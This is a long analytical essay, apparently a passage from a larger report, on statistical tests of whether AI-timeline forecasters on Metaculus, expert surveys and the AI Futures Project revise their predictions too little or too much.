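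Yudkowsky's complaint still has some merit. One commenter on Lewis's essay agreed that beliefs needn't follow a random walk, but argued that forecasters often update sluggishly, so a predictable trend is some evidence that they are doing so. He guessed that such trends on Metaculus were about twice as likely under sluggish updating as under correct updating, though he admitted making the number up. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was only criticising how Metaculus had responded to recent progress in AI. A trend may also come from overreaction. A reply to *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one person after another announce a new belief and counts each announcement as fresh evidence, though they all rely on the same facts. This person has already moved too far, and jumping to the end of the trend would increase the error.

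Lewis's remedy is to check calibration over many questions. Events that a forecaster puts at 80% should happen about 80% of the time, whether 80% was the first forecast or the tenth. That works for elections, which recur, but HLMI will arrive for the first time only once.

### Why dates behave differently

The martingale rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, but not necessarily to other ways of expressing the same belief. Some forecasting researchers prefer log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If a forecaster at 20% expects to be at either 10% or 30% next year, with equal chances, the expected probability is still 20%, but the expected log-odds fall from −1.39 to −1.52. An analyst who averaged revisions in log-odds would find a downward drift even in a perfectly rational panel.

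Median dates have the same problem. For the person who thinks HLMI has a 2% chance of arriving in any given year, the median date is always about 34 years away. A year from now, there is a 98% chance that this date will have moved one year later and a 2% chance that HLMI will have arrived, about 33 years before the old median. On average, the date moves later by 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 33 years, or about four months. The mean date would not move on average, but answers of "never" make it useless for AI timelines.

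### The no-news revision

How far should a median date move if the only news is that the event hasn't happened yet? Pruss discusses a cable technician who may come at any time during the day. As the morning passes without a visit, some of the morning arrival times are ruled out but none of the afternoon ones are, so an afternoon visit becomes more likely.

The same reasoning gives an exact formula. Let F(t) be the probability that someone gave, at the start, to the event happening within t years. Suppose s years pass without it and the person learns nothing else. The probability that it happens by year m is now

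[F(m) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)].

The new median is the m that makes this equal to one half, which gives

F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2.

If a person had given a 10% chance to HLMI arriving in the years that have now passed without it, their new median is the old 55% point. The number of years between the old 50% and 55% points depends on the shape of the distribution. The table shows three people who gave a median of 2056 for HLMI in 2026 and answer again in 2029.

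| View of HLMI in 2026 | Chance given to the first three years | Median date in 2029 | Chance of HLMI by 2040, 2026 → 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same known chance every year | 6.7% | 2059 | 28% → 22% |
| Same chance every year, but unknown | 9.1% | 2062 | 32% → 25% |
| Almost no chance in the near term | 0.3% | two weeks later than before | 5% → 4.7% |

In the first row, the hazard (the chance that the event happens in the next year if it has not happened yet) is constant, as in the 2% example, so the date moves one year later each year.

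The person in the second row doesn't know the hazard. Each year without HLMI is a small piece of evidence that the hazard is low, so their median time to HLMI grows. For this person, the chance that HLMI has not arrived after t years (the survival function) is 30/(30 + t), which reaches one half at t = 30. After three years without HLMI, the chance of a further u years without it is 33/(33 + u), which reaches one half at u = 33. The new median is therefore 36 years from the start, six years later than the original median.

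Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, takes this view of AGI. As Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains, Davidson treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The user picks the chance for the first year of AI research and a number of "virtual successes", which controls how fast the estimate responds to failure. With a first-year chance of 1 in 30 and one virtual success, the next year's chance after n failed years is 1/(30 + n), which gives almost the same curve as the second row. Davidson then updates his estimates for the failure to develop AGI by 2020, a no-news revision that covers the whole history of the field.

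The person in the third row gave the first three years a 0.3% chance, so the new median is the old 50.15% point. If the cumulative probability rises by four percentage points a year around 2056, the median moves about two weeks later. The shift is small because someone who was already sure that HLMI was decades away learns almost nothing when it doesn't arrive.

All three gave the same median in 2026, so a survey that collected only medians could not show whether a move to 2059 in 2029 reflected no news, growing optimism about fast progress, or the opposite. In the first row, 2059 is the median expected without news. It is three years earlier than expected in the second row and almost three years later than expected in the third. A question about the next few years would distinguish the three.

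ESPAI's 10% date moved from 2025 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2023 survey, a smaller delay than the formula implies for the passage of time alone. For any percentile q, the formula is F(m) = F(s) + q(1 − F(s)). A smooth curve through the 2016 survey's 10% and 50% dates puts about 8% of the probability before 2023. If one person had held that curve and learned only that HLMI had not arrived, their 10% date would have moved to about 2030 and their 50% date from 2061 to about 2065. The 2023 survey's dates were 2027 and 2047, both earlier than this update would produce.

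But no one person held that curve, and applying the formula to a group's average can give badly wrong dates. Take two people in 2026, one who thinks HLMI has a 10% chance each year and one who thinks 1%. Their averaged curve reaches 50% in 2043. If five years pass without HLMI and neither learns anything else, each still expects the same chance per year, so the averaged date moves back five years, to 2048. An analyst who applied the formula to the averaged curve would predict 2057, because the formula treats the two people as one person who is unsure which hazard is right and comes to favour the low one. In fact, neither has changed their mind. The benchmark dates of 2030 and 2065 may therefore be too late, and with enough disagreement the 10% date could have moved to 2027 with no news. Panel organisers can avoid the problem by applying the formula to each member's own distribution before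 averaging.

### How much a probability should move

The martingale rule limits the size of revisions as well as their average direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turn this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of a person's squared revisions and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the probability p is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

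The proof takes one line of algebra. If p is the old probability and q the new one, then

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The expected value of q is p, so both sides average zero. The test doesn't require knowing whether the event happened, so it works between any two waves, decades before anyone can score a forecast of HLMI.

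Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance and expects to be at either 30% or 50% next year, with equal probability. Movement, the squared change in the forecast, will be 0.1² = 0.01 either way. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), is 0.24 now and will be either 0.21 or 0.25 next year, an average of 0.23. The expected reduction in uncertainty is therefore 0.01, the same as the expected movement.

Suppose the forecaster swings from 40% to 60% and back, three times over. The six revisions add up to 0.24 of movement, and uncertainty is no lower than at the start. Since uncertainty cannot fall below zero, 0.24 is the most movement that someone starting at 40% should expect over the entire life of the question, including the final jump to 0% or 100%. A panel whose forecasts often swung like this on many separate questions would be moving too much. Suppose instead that a forecaster climbs from 50% to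 95% in nine steps of five points. Movement is only 0.0225, while uncertainty falls by 0.2025, nine times as much. If most forecasters became this confident this smoothly on many unrelated questions, they would be reacting too little to each piece of news.

We can infer much less from one forecaster's record on one question. Augenblick and Rabin show that no amount of smoothness in a single series can rule out rational updating, because the forecaster may have been watching for a disaster that never came, like the die player waiting for a zero. Large swings can rule it out, but only if there are very many of them. If someone who starts at 50% updates rationally, their total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07. Exceeding that would take more than fifty swings of twenty points, and a monthly panel allows at most 35 revisions in three years. For tests that pool many series,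 Augenblick and Rabin recommend total movement of at least 3, equivalent to 300 revisions of ten points.

A study of 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 found that their forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. In the study's simplest model, overreacting to new evidence and neglecting older evidence both produce too much movement, while underreacting to new evidence and clinging to an existing view produce too little.

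These errors can also cancel out. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A panel of AI experts with the same habits might move too much in quiet months and too little after a breakthrough, and still pass the test overall.

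The equality fixes the expected total but not the timing. In *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, where "doom" means a catastrophe caused by AI, Thomas Kwa calculates that someone who starts at 50% and moves in steps of one percentage point needs about 2,500 steps on average to reach certainty. That is four to five a week if the evidence comes in evenly over ten years. A colleague, Lawrence, replied with the opposite case, in which doom is equally likely to happen at any time in those ten years and gives no warning. The forecast would then move by about a tenth of a point in most weeks, and by a large amount only if doom happened. The two later agreed that both patterns are mathematically possible, but that the second rarely describes a well-informed person.

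If a panel member at the end of 2026 gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2040, and evidence arrives evenly over those 14 years, the expected squared revision is 0.25/14 a year, or a typical annual revision of about 13 percentage points. Members who move by only two or three points a year are either reacting too little or expecting most of the evidence to arrive late, and it would be worth asking them which.

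Two practical problems affect AI surveys more than most others. The first is that careless answers create false movement. If a respondent's answers vary at random around their true belief with a standard deviation of five points, each revision adds 0.005 of excess movement on average, twice the movement from a genuine five-point revision. The second is that expected dates cannot replace probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could come from a rational person if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A respondent whose expected date jumps from 2040 to 2090 and back may have had good reasons, and an analyst would need to know the variance of the respondent's distribution to judge. When a respondent instead gives the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst can calculate the variance from that answer.

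### A thousand respondents and one history

The movement test describes an average over all the ways events might have gone, but everyone in a panel sees the same events. If a new model does better than expected, a thousand rational members may all shorten their timelines in the same month because of the same piece of luck.

Correlation between members' revisions greatly reduces the effective sample size. If the revisions of any two members have a correlation of r, the average revision of n members is about as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent revisions. With a thousand members and a correlation of only 0.2, that is about five independent revisions, and adding another thousand members would make almost no difference. Asking about more subjects helps only if different news drives the answers, and the answers to a dozen questions about the pace of AI probably depend on the same few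 releases.

Economists learned to allow for mistakes that forecasters share when testing whether they use information well. Keane and Runkle (1990), in *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, did not reject rationality in a panel of professional forecasters, whereas most earlier studies had. They give four reasons for the difference, one of which is that their standard errors allow for forecasters making the same mistake at the same time. Augenblick and Rabin likewise group their errors by event as well as by person, and they had 291 events. LEAP's first repeated question covers only one interval of less than a year, so we can learn from the small rise in the experts' mean forecast how they responded to the news in that period, but hardly anything about whether they respond to news correctly in general.

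### Learning about the long run

Waiting for more history helps, though perhaps more slowly than one might hope. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024) point out in *Learning about the Long Run* that the usual tests of forecasts assume forecasters already know the process behind the numbers, when in fact they have to learn it as they go. For example, professional forecasts of the US three-month Treasury bill rate from 1981 to 2019 were too high by an average of 0.7 percentage points at a horizon of four quarters. This persistent error looks like a failure to learn, since interest rates were falling for most of the period and the forecasters had decades to notice.

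To see whether rational people could make such mistakes, Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who update perfectly. In their model, the interest rate is the sum of a long-run level that wanders and a temporary part that fades. The forecasters see only the total and must infer how much of each change will last. In one set of 500 simulated histories, each as long as the period from 1951 to 2019, they start out believing that changes fade faster than they do, and by the end they still considerably underestimate how long changes last. Quarterly ups and downs contain little information about the long run, and when a change does last, the forecasters can't easily tell which part of the model is responsible.

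These simulated forecasters fail the standard tests even though they make no errors of reasoning. The correlation between one forecast error and the next is 0.16 to 0.19. When they start out believing that changes last longer than they do, the correlation is negative, between −0.26 and −0.34, which an economist would interpret as overreaction. When their initial beliefs are centred on the truth, it is close to zero. So the direction of the apparent bias depends on the forecasters' initial beliefs. They could not have corrected it by studying their past errors, because they had already used that information, and at every point they expected their future forecasts to be unbiased.

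This is consistent with the martingale rule, which averages over every history the forecaster thought possible, whereas a panel observes only one. A researcher who in 2016 thought rapid AI progress unlikely, and then lived through it, could rationally shorten their timeline in survey after survey. The drift would look predictable to someone who knew how fast progress had been, but the researcher couldn't have known that in 2016. Yudkowsky's better reasoner, who jumped ahead six years earlier, may have reasoned better or may just have started with a belief that turned out closer to the truth.

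Farmer and colleagues note that learning is much faster when the same pattern repeats often, as with the daily and yearly cycles of the weather. AI panels can use this by also asking about things that recur every few months, such as the best score on a given test. If members underestimate those scores for several years running, slow learning becomes a much weaker explanation for their errors.

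## Do forecasters revise too little or too much?

Since the 1980s, economists have tested how forecasters revise their forecasts. A panel's average forecast usually moves too slowly, while its individual members often move too far. Both can be true of the same people at the same time, although the results seem to conflict. Careless answers can also make a forecaster who revises too slowly look like one who revises too far.

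### Comparing one revision with the next

In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test that needs nothing but the forecasts. Let Fₜ be the forecast of a fixed event in wave t, and let rₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ be the revision since the previous wave. The test fits the line

rₜ = a + b·rₜ₋₁ + error.

A rational forecaster's next revision averages zero whatever the last one was, so b should be zero. A positive b means that forecasters revise too little at first and then revise further in the same direction. If b is negative, they revise too much and later reverse some of the change.

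Suppose b is 0.5 and a panel member raises their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2040 from 30% to 36%. We should expect them to add another 3 points in the next wave, 1.5 in the wave after that, and so on, for a total of 6 more points. They would have done better to go straight to 42%. In general, the full response to the news is the observed revision divided by 1 − b.

Nordhaus tried this on macroeconomic and energy forecasts and mostly found positive correlations. He suggested that people break surprises to themselves gradually.

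### Comparing revisions with errors

The best-known modern test also uses the outcome. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, take the average forecast of a panel and ask whether its latest revision predicts its error:

x − Fₜ = c + β(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + error,

where x is what eventually happened. For inflation forecasts in the US SPF, they estimate a β of about 1.2. So if the average forecaster has just raised an inflation forecast by half a percentage point, inflation will on average come in another 0.6 points above the new forecast.

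One explanation is that only some forecasters look at the news each quarter. Let λ be the share who don't, and let Eₜ be the forecast that an up-to-date person would make. The average forecast is then

Fₜ = (1 − λ)Eₜ + λFₜ₋₁,

and rearranging gives

Eₜ − Fₜ = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁).

The term in square brackets is β. A β of 1.2 implies that λ is about 0.54, so the typical forecaster would update once every six or seven months. That fits an earlier paper, Coibion and Gorodnichenko's *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?*, which follows average forecasts in three surveys after shocks to the economy. Half of the initial error in these forecasts takes between six months and a year to disappear.

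Philippe Andrade and Hervé Le Bihan tested the explanation directly in *Inattentive Professional Forecasters* (2013) by counting how many members of the European Central Bank's survey changed their forecasts for a given calendar year. About 75% did so each quarter, so even professional forecasters are sometimes inattentive. But a λ of 0.54 would mean that fewer than half update each quarter. The two figures come from different surveys and needn't match exactly, but the gap suggests that something else also slows revisions to the average forecast. Andrade and Le Bihan found that forecasters disagreed even when they had all just updated, which suggests that they had different information.

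For AI timelines, the trouble with this test is x, which nobody may know for many years. But the equation for the average forecast has another consequence. Subtracting each wave's equation from the next one gives

Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁ = λ(Fₜ₋₁ − Fₜ₋₂) + (1 − λ)(Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁).

An up-to-date person's revisions are unpredictable, so λ is also the slope from regressing one average revision on the previous one, which is Nordhaus's b applied to the average forecast. We can compute it from three survey waves about the same event, without knowing the outcome.

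### Slow averages and jumpy individuals

Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer ran the Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression on individuals' forecasts in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020). They used forecasts of growth, inflation, interest rates and other variables from the US SPF and the Blue Chip panel. β was mostly positive for the average forecast, as before, but mostly negative for individuals, so someone who had just raised a forecast tended to have raised it too far.

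Private information can reconcile the two. Imagine a panel forecasting next year's best score on an AI test. Everyone starts at 50, and the score will turn out to be 60. Each member has private evidence, such as experience with an unreleased model or a conversation with a colleague. This evidence is right on average, but any one member's evidence is as uncertain as the starting forecast. Each member's best forecast is therefore halfway between 50 and the score their evidence indicates. Since the evidence averages 60, the average forecast rises to 55, which is five points too low even though nobody has made a mistake.

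Suppose instead that members trust their own evidence too much and move 70% of the way. The average rises to 57, which is still too low. But a member whose evidence pointed to 80 now forecasts 71, when the best forecast from that evidence was 65. The average has a remaining error of 3 after a revision of 7, so its β is about 0.43. The individual has an expected error of −6 after a revision of 21, so the individual β is about −0.29. The average underreacts because no single member has seen all the evidence, and pooling it would justify a larger move than any of them should make alone.

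Economists disagree about whether individuals generally overreact. Jeff Fuhrer of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied individual answers in both SPFs and in the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, and found that the most robust pattern was underreaction to new information. Bordalo and colleagues also found exceptions to overreaction, including forecasts of unemployment and short-term interest rates. So economists have no standard correction to apply to an AI expert's revisions. The evidence on averages is much more consistent. If the average of an AI panel moves after some news, there is reason to expect it to move somewhat further in the same direction.

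| Test | What it compares | Waves on the same event | Linked individuals | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, for individuals | One revision with the next | 3 | Yes | No |
| Nordhaus, for the average | One average revision with the next | 3 | No, if membership is stable | No |
| Coibion and Gorodnichenko | Average revision with average error | 2 | No, if membership is stable | Yes |
| Bordalo and colleagues | Individual revision with individual error | 2 | Yes | Yes |
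| Andrade and Le Bihan | Share of members who revise | 2 | Yes | No |
| Augenblick and Rabin | Movement with reduction in uncertainty | 2 | Yes | No |

Only the tests that don't need outcomes suit timelines, and they require at least three waves. Three waves give one pair of revisions for the panel average, which isn't enough to fit a line. They also give one pair for each member, but all the pairs come from the same history, so a line fitted across members can mislead. Suppose half the panel follows benchmark scores closely, the other half ignores them, and scores beat expectations in both intervals. The first half will raise its forecasts twice, and the second half will hardly move. Members with large revisions in the first interval will also have large ones in the second, so b will be positive even if every member responded correctly.

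### How careless answers imitate overreaction

Respondents don't report their beliefs exactly. They round, misremember the question, or would have typed 35% instead of 30% on another afternoon. Write the reported probability as yₜ = pₜ + eₜ, where pₜ is the belief and eₜ is a random error with variance σ², independent from wave to wave. The reported revision is then

dₜ = (pₜ − pₜ₋₁) + eₜ − eₜ₋₁.

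The error eₜ appears in two consecutive revisions with opposite signs. If someone accidentally answers five points too high in the spring, the spring revision is five points too high and the summer revision is five points too low. For a rational forecaster whose true revisions have variance v, the correlation between successive reported revisions is

−σ² / (v + 2σ²).

The correlation between a forecaster's successive revisions should be zero, but random errors in the answers make it negative. If the forecaster's beliefs never change, it reaches −0.5. Bordalo and colleagues' regression would produce a β of the same size for a rational but careless forecaster, because an answer that is accidentally too high raises the revision and lowers the error, measured as the outcome minus the forecast. Some of the overreaction that economists have measured in individuals may therefore be noise. This has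 little effect on the average of a large panel, since independent errors mostly cancel out.

Frequent surveys make the problem worse. The member in the earlier example, at the end of 2026, gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance and expects the evidence to arrive evenly. The table shows what happens if this person's answers have a random error of five percentage points.

| Time between waves | Typical true revision | Correlation between successive reported revisions |
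|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.9 points | −0.39 |
| Three months | 6.7 points | −0.26 |
| One year | 13.4 points | −0.11 |

True revisions grow with the gap between waves, while the noise stays the same. Analysts of a monthly panel should therefore run the test on answers several months apart.

*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* shows the pattern in real forecasts. It checks the median forecasts on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions for the slow drift that Scott Alexander suspected. In general, a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next. The reversals were stronger on questions with few predictions, as noise would produce, because one person's odd answer moves the median more on those questions. On the most popular questions, the author estimated by eye a slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next and nothing after two days, but had little confidence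 that it was real.

The noise can be measured. The organisers pick a random part of the panel and put the same question to them again a week or two later, when little news has come in. The belief has hardly changed, so the variance of the difference between the two answers is about 2σ². With that figure, an analyst can correct the slope:

b = [Cov(dₜ, dₜ₋₁) + σ²] / [Var(d) − 2σ²].

Suppose the person in the table is slow to update, with a true b of 0.3 from month to month. The reported revisions will have a correlation of about −0.32, so the analyst would wrongly diagnose overreaction. The correction recovers 0.3 if σ² is known exactly, but an estimate of σ² from a retest of 100 people is typically off by about 14%. If the estimate is 22 squared points instead of the true 25, the corrected slope falls from 0.3 to 0.07. The retest works much better when waves are a year apart. With a true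 b of 0.3 from year to year, the same error lowers the corrected slope only to 0.27.

When a survey asks people the same question twice to measure noise, those who remember their first answer will repeat it, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. A longer delay gives them time to forget, but also time for news to change their views. If the news moves everyone's answer equally, it doesn't affect the variance of the changes, so a delay of two weeks is usually better than one of two days.

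A panel with at least four waves can also avoid the effect of noise by comparing the first revision with the third. These revisions share no answer, so independent errors cannot create a correlation between them. This test has less power, because any real momentum will have faded by the third revision.

### LEAP's first repeated question

LEAP had repeated only one question by its eighth wave, on how important AI will be by 2040. The question has a fixed target, and its respondents are linked across waves. The experts' average rose by 0.20 points on Silver's scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

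These averages show net change, in which rises and falls cancel, rather than gross change, which counts movement in either direction. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, about 40 rose by more than one point, about 29 fell by more than one, and 195 stayed within a point of their first answer. So 69 people moved by more than a point, but rises of that size outnumbered falls by only about 11. Someone comparing two separate samples would have seen only the small net rise and might have concluded that opinion was stable.

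The rise in the average also can't come from those 11 people alone unless a few of them moved very far. If individual changes followed a bell curve with 15% above +1 and 11% below −1, the average change would be less than 0.1, but it was at least twice that. Either many of the 195 moved up a little or a few moved up a lot, and the individual data would show which.

Random error could explain much of the change in individual answers, but not the rise in their average. For careless answering to produce all of the large moves, each answer would need a random error of about 0.6 points, equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability from "technology of the decade" (level 7) to "technology of the epoch" (level 10). That seems like a lot for experts who spend most of an hour on a survey, but perhaps half as much would be unsurprising, and there is no retest to measure the actual error.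 Across 264 people, random errors of 0.6 points would typically move the average by only about 0.05 points, too little to explain the rise.

The Forecasting Research Institute also reports which level each person thought most likely, and the change looks larger on this measure. Among matched experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice switched from the decade to the century. But this measure can overstate revision, because someone whose probabilities for two adjacent levels move from 36% and 34% to 34% and 36% changes category while barely changing their mind.

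The superforecasters started lower and rose more, which narrowed their gap with the experts from 0.36 to 0.17 points. Random error can't explain this convergence, since nobody sorted members into the two groups by their first answer. But it does produce some convergence between individuals even when nobody changes their mind, because an unusually low first answer is more likely than others to contain a downward error. If beliefs across the panel have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the errors in answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, a member who was one point below average in the first wave will on average answer 0.36 points higher in the next. An analyst who divides the panel into optimists and sceptics using the first wave therefore shouldn't assume that a later rise among the sceptics reflects a change in their beliefs.

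Two waves give each member only one revision, so Nordhaus's test can't be run. The data don't show whether a member whose forecast rose by a point changed it all at once or in small steps, or whether the members who revised most will keep moving in the same direction or reverse. Asking the same question a third time would show this. Until then, the data are consistent with members having fully adjusted to nine months of news or only halfway.

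Another question from the eighth wave will resolve much sooner, allowing the tests that require outcomes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes at a given success rate. In April 2026 the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Only members who answered after that could have known that most of the year's expected progress had already happened. If the institute repeats such a question, it will need the date of each answer to tell whether members updated slowly or answered before new results came out.

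### Metaculus since 2020

Metaculus has collected forecasts of when AGI will arrive continuously since 2020, so its series have far more points than any survey. According to the technology site The Decoder, the community's date for a weak form of general AI was 2050 in early 2020. It was later October 2042, and about a year after that it was January 2026. The date also changed direction between those points. One user read the chart as showing a low of 2032 in August 2020 and a rise to 2047 by October 2021.

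We can't learn much from these swings about how people revise their forecasts. The number of forecasters on the question grew from about 20 to 747, so newcomers supplied nearly all of the later forecasts. The early swings come from a small group in which a few arrivals could shift the median by years. Forecasts also stay on the site after the people who made them stop paying attention. Alexander gives the example of many people predicting 80% before a decisive event, after which a few more people join each day and predict 10%. The combined forecast then declines for days, although everyone who is paying attention agrees on 10%. The equation above for the average forecast describes this effect, with λ representing the abandoned predictions. Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

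Forecasts on the site's harder question about general AI have moved later. The question requires one system that can pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of academic knowledge and programming. The reference site Longterm Wiki keeps a copy of a page written after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which puts the median around the middle of 2030, with quartiles at the end of 2026 and in March 2039. According to another copy on Longterm Wiki, the date was April 2033 on February 26, 2026, when about 1,800 people had made forecasts.

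The passage of time may account for most of this shift of nearly three years, even though it looks like growing doubt. Suppose the earlier distribution had put 15% of its probability on the period before February 2026. With no other news, the new median would be the old 57.5% point, which a straight line between the old median and upper quartile puts in early 2033. Elapsed time probably explains a somewhat smaller shift than that, both because the curve is likely to be steepest near the median and because this is a group's forecast. Even so, it would have been hard to defend the claim that forecasters had lost faith in AGI.

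### The AI Futures Project's revisions

A longer record of individual revisions comes from Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which each of them thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, going back to 2018 for Kokotajlo and 2021 for Lifland. Three updates in 2026 continue the record, although they emphasise other milestones. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. With a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the company would rather leave its research to AI alone than to a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

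| Forecaster | Period | Milestone | 50% date before | 50% date after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 to early 2020 | AGI | 2070 | 2050 | 20 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo | Early to Nov 2020 | AGI, then "point of no return" | 2050 | 2030 | 20 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo | Nov 2020 to Aug 2021 | "Point of no return", then AGI | 2030 | 2029 | 1 year earlier |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2021 to Dec 2022 | AGI | 2029 | 2027 | 2 years earlier |
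| Kokotajlo | Dec 2022 to Jan 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2027 | None |
| Kokotajlo | Jan to Feb 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2028 | **1 year later** |
| Kokotajlo | Feb to Aug 2025 | AGI | 2028 | End of 2029 | **About 1.5 years later** |
| Kokotajlo | Aug 2025 to Jan 2026 | AGI | End of 2029 | Dec 2030 | **1 year later** |
| Kokotajlo | Jan to Apr 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | About 1.5 years earlier |
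| Kokotajlo | Apr to Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Nov 2027 | Over half a year earlier |
| Kokotajlo | Aug to Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 | At least a year earlier |
| Lifland | 2021 to Jul 2022 | AGI | 2060 | 2050 | 10 years earlier |
| Lifland | Jul 2022 to Jan 2024 | AGI | 2050 | 2038 | 12 years earlier |
| Lifland | Jan to mid-2024 | AGI | 2038 | 2035 | 3 years earlier |
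| Lifland | Mid- to Dec 2024 | AGI | 2035 | 2032 | 3 years earlier |
| Lifland | Dec 2024 to Apr 2025 | AGI | 2032 | 2031 | 1 year earlier |
| Lifland | Apr to Jul 2025 | AGI | 2031 | 2033 | **2 years later** |
| Lifland | Jul 2025 to Jan 2026 | AGI | 2033 | Jan 2035 | **About 1.5 years later** |
| Lifland | Jan to Apr 2026 | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | About 1.5 years earlier |
| Lifland | Apr to Aug 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2030 | Jan 2030 | About half a year earlier |
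| Lifland | Aug to Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | After 2028 | 2027 | More than a year earlier |

The early rows are uncertain. Kokotajlo's 2070 is a guess at his median, based on the 30% chance he had given a related event happening by 2040. His 2030 was for a "point of no return", which could come before or after AGI. Both men also mostly recorded forecasts when they had something new to say, so the list leaves out many months when they would have repeated their previous answer.

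Kokotajlo's row shows the same date, 2027, for two years, but it still contains a revision, because the time left before that date shrank from about four and a half years to two and a half. Someone who thought the yearly chance of AGI was constant would have moved the date to 2029 over that period, so keeping it at 2027 meant that he had come to expect faster progress. During 2025, his date slipped by roughly three and a half years. The passage of time explains one of those years if he thought the yearly chance was constant and known, and about two if he thought it was constant but unknown. The rest fits the reasons he gave, which were a new argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and the feeling that events were running behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

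Several newspapers overstated that slippage by a year. They compared a new median with 2027, the year the team had thought most likely when asked in 2025, but Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared.

The reasons also show that some revisions have causes other than news about AI. Lifland's move to 2033 in July 2025 came partly from correcting mistakes in the team's own model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced that model, put full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before then. But the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes most of the change to new evidence. The latest AI models had longer time horizons, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizons' doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

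In August the forecasts moved a little further. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the team's timelines as slightly shorter. But in the same update, the AI Futures Project changed what it was forecasting. The forecasts now assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. The team admitted that it had been unclear about this before and that its members had been making different assumptions. Anyone who had previously allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier date without changing their views about AI, and a shift of half a year is small enough that the new assumption could explain all of it.

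The November revision was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a factor that high by November. All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to outdo top experts at virtually all cognitive work would exist before 2028.

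A jump like this can be rational. Suppose that in August a forecaster gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and would have raised that to 60% on learning of a factor of 1.7. If the forecaster put the chance of learning that at 4%, the August forecast was consistent as long as the other outcomes would have lowered it by an average of 1.25 points. The size of the jump therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster underreacted earlier. That depends on whether 4% was too low given what people knew in August. The team suspects that it was, since it spends part of the update looking for flaws in its model.

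In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that many people updated too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace of development, he says, so people who waited for METR to confirm it should have updated months earlier. He also worries that some are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and he puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year at somewhat under 50%. The two complaints are compatible, as they are for economic forecasters. Checking them would require many people's August and November probabilities for the same event, but most of those who publicly changed their minds had not recorded a probability.

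### What a run of same-direction revisions supports

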